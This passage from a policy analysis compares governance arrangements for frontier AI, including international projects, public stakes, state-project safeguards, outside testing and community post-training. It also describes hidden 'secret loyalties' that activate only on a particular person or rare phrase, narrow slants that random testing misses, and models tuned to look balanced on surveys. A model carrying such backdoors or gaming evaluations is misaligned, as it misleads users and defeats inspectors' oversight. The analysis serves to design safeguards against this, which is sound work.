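The plan has the same basic weakness as a national monopoly, because it removes rival developers at the frontier. However, a treaty wouldn't necessarily stop countries outside it from building rivals. The Soviet Union and its allies built Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat, and China might build a rival AI project. That would give the public another source, but it would also undermine the plan's main purpose, which is to give one project time to develop AI safely.

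Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives it considers, but it worries that such a project could be more bureaucratic and concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would. Its doubts have grown since it first wrote the plan, partly because it now thinks companies may have good commercial reasons to make AI safe.

### Public shareholdings

The separate public fund Kalash proposes, with few or no votes, would change much less. Ministries that regulate or buy AI would have no part in running it, and any board seats would go to independent trustees who could consider only the fund's financial interests.

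This arrangement doesn't change who trains or uses a model, so it has almost no direct effect on what people believe. But its profits could pay for public compute. Selling $1 billion of shares would fund about nine grants the size of BharatGen's.

Kalash wants a firm rule that a public stake gives a company no protection from competition law, no exemption from liability and no preference when the government buys AI. The rule is meant to keep the government's financial interest from weakening its regulation. Courts could enforce it, but they can't easily detect when an official quietly decides not to open an investigation.

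### Safeguards inside one state project

A government that creates a single project can divide authority within it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to stop the project. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each new stage, including the start of training, the first use inside the project and any new access to outside systems.

One model for its appointments is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. That board has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. If approving a new stage required two-thirds of a full board, four members would have to agree, so one party could not do it alone.

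Any member of a technical team could order a short halt, but a longer one would need approval from more senior staff. Employees could take a disagreement to a panel outside their chain of command and have someone else present it, so their managers wouldn't learn who had complained. An inspector general with technical expertise would investigate the project, and a separate team would estimate its risks.

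Hastings-Woodhouse designed these measures to prevent accidents and loss of control, and left concentration of power out of the report's scope. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe and, as far as possible, stay out of decisions about how the government used it, so a model whose answers always defended the president could pass every checkpoint.

Protections for employees have a similar gap. One American law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but a slanted account of an election is not obviously a danger to either. An employee who found such an account would probably have to argue that officials had broken a law or abused their authority.

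A government could extend the safeguards to the model's answers. The project could keep a permanent log of every change to post-training and system prompts, including who ordered it. Outside inspectors could read the log and test the model before and after each change. They would also need permission to publish what they found. Under current law, reports by the Pentagon's inspector general become public within 60 days of reaching Congress, except for material that might threaten national security. A government could use that exception to hide an embarrassing result.

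### Published rules and outside tests

Developers can publish the rules they want a model to follow so that outsiders can compare its answers with those rules. Outsiders can easily check whether a model presents both sides of political questions, but checking whether it is fair is much harder because people disagree about what fairness means.

Publishing the rules a model follows also doesn't determine who writes them. Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles its models should follow, but adopted only one of the principles they voted for. Peter and Devlin (2025) cite this in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* as an example of public consultation that leaves the company in charge.

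Outside tests mainly weaken the fourth step of the argument, from controlling a model to shaping its answers, because an owner who expects exposure has less to gain from a slant. They work well when the slant is broad or the tester knows where to look. Suppose an owner slants a model on one topic in 1,000. A test of 41 random topics, the number of questions the New York Times put to Grok, would have only a 4 per cent chance of including a slanted one. A tester would need about 3,000 topics for a 95 per cent chance. A more efficient test would begin with subjects in which the owner has an obvious interest, such as its competitors, its lawsuits and laws that would affect it.

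Secret loyalties are harder to find. A model might behave normally until it recognises a particular person or a rare phrase, and a tester could ask millions of questions without triggering the hidden behaviour. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding it if they could also examine the training data and the records of who changed the model, but someone who could secretly alter a model might be able to alter those records too.

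Tests also need realistic questions. In Tapestry's trials, extra training on material from a particular culture changed a model's answers to surveys about values but had no significant effect on its behavior in open conversation. A tester who used only the survey would have thought the training had worked. An owner could likewise make a model look balanced in surveys while leaving its ordinary advice unchanged.

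### Letting communities set a model's values

Peter and Devlin propose giving people affected by a model more control over its post-training, with arrangements that vary by use. A community might train a small add-on that determines how video game characters represent it, and withdraw a studio's permission to use the add-on if the studio misused it. But Peter and Devlin don't think every group should always have its own model. Voting advice needs more shared oversight, because separate models for each party could leave voters hearing only what they already believe.

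One proposal for elections is for democratic institutions or civil society groups to build a chatbot that summarises and cites an agreed set of sources. It would give a range of reasonable positions on each issue instead of one answer. Parties, ordinary citizens and independent monitors would help design it, and a central authority might have to settle disagreements they couldn't resolve.

Whoever chooses the chatbot's sources and decides which positions are reasonable would have considerable influence. If the governing party controlled those decisions, it could leave out a new party or an unwelcome report while every citation remained accurate. The chatbot would therefore need guarantees of independence like a public broadcaster's, and voters would still need other sources.

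Peter and Devlin think that perhaps only richer democracies could afford the kind of post-training best suited to consistent voting advice. Add-ons are cheaper, but many communities lack the time or expertise to make them. An add-on also leaves the base model under its owner's control, and Tapestry's trials suggest that a group could believe it had changed a model's values when it had mainly changed how the model answered surveys.

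### Who could suppress an answer

The table compares what would happen under each arrangement if somebody powerful wanted to suppress a true answer, assuming that the government obeys the courts.

| Arrangement | How many must agree to suppress the answer | Who could detect it | Who could offer another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies, with or without a passive public stake | Every leading developer, or one shared supplier or regulator that can pressure them all | Rivals, journalists and outside testers | Any rival, or someone running an open-weight model |
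| An open base model with national versions | Whoever controls each version, or one central team if the base model omits the answer | Anyone who compares the versions | Anyone with enough chips to run and alter a copy |
| Public compute alongside private companies | The companies and each small developer, though one funding office could pressure many of the small ones | University researchers as well as rivals | Small developers, usually with weaker models |
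| Open global investment in several companies | The people who control each company, or the host government if it can pressure them all | Rivals, outside testers and shareholders | Any rival |
| Open global investment in one company | One group of controlling shareholders or managers | Outside testers and shareholders, with no domestic rival at the frontier | Someone using an older or foreign model |
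| An international project | One government, the United States, for an ordinary decision, or two-thirds of the votes for a major one | Officials from other members, and users who compare it with other sources | Developers below the training limit, or a rival bloc |
| A state project with safeguards | One government, plus four of five board members if the board's powers cover answers | Inspectors, employees and Congress | Someone using an older, smaller or foreign model |
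| A state monopoly without safeguards | One government | Employees who risk prosecution, and users who compare it with other sources | Someone using an older, smaller or foreign model, where the law allows it |
| Community control of post-training | Each community, or the base model's owner | Other communities and outside testers | Another community, though perhaps with the same base model |
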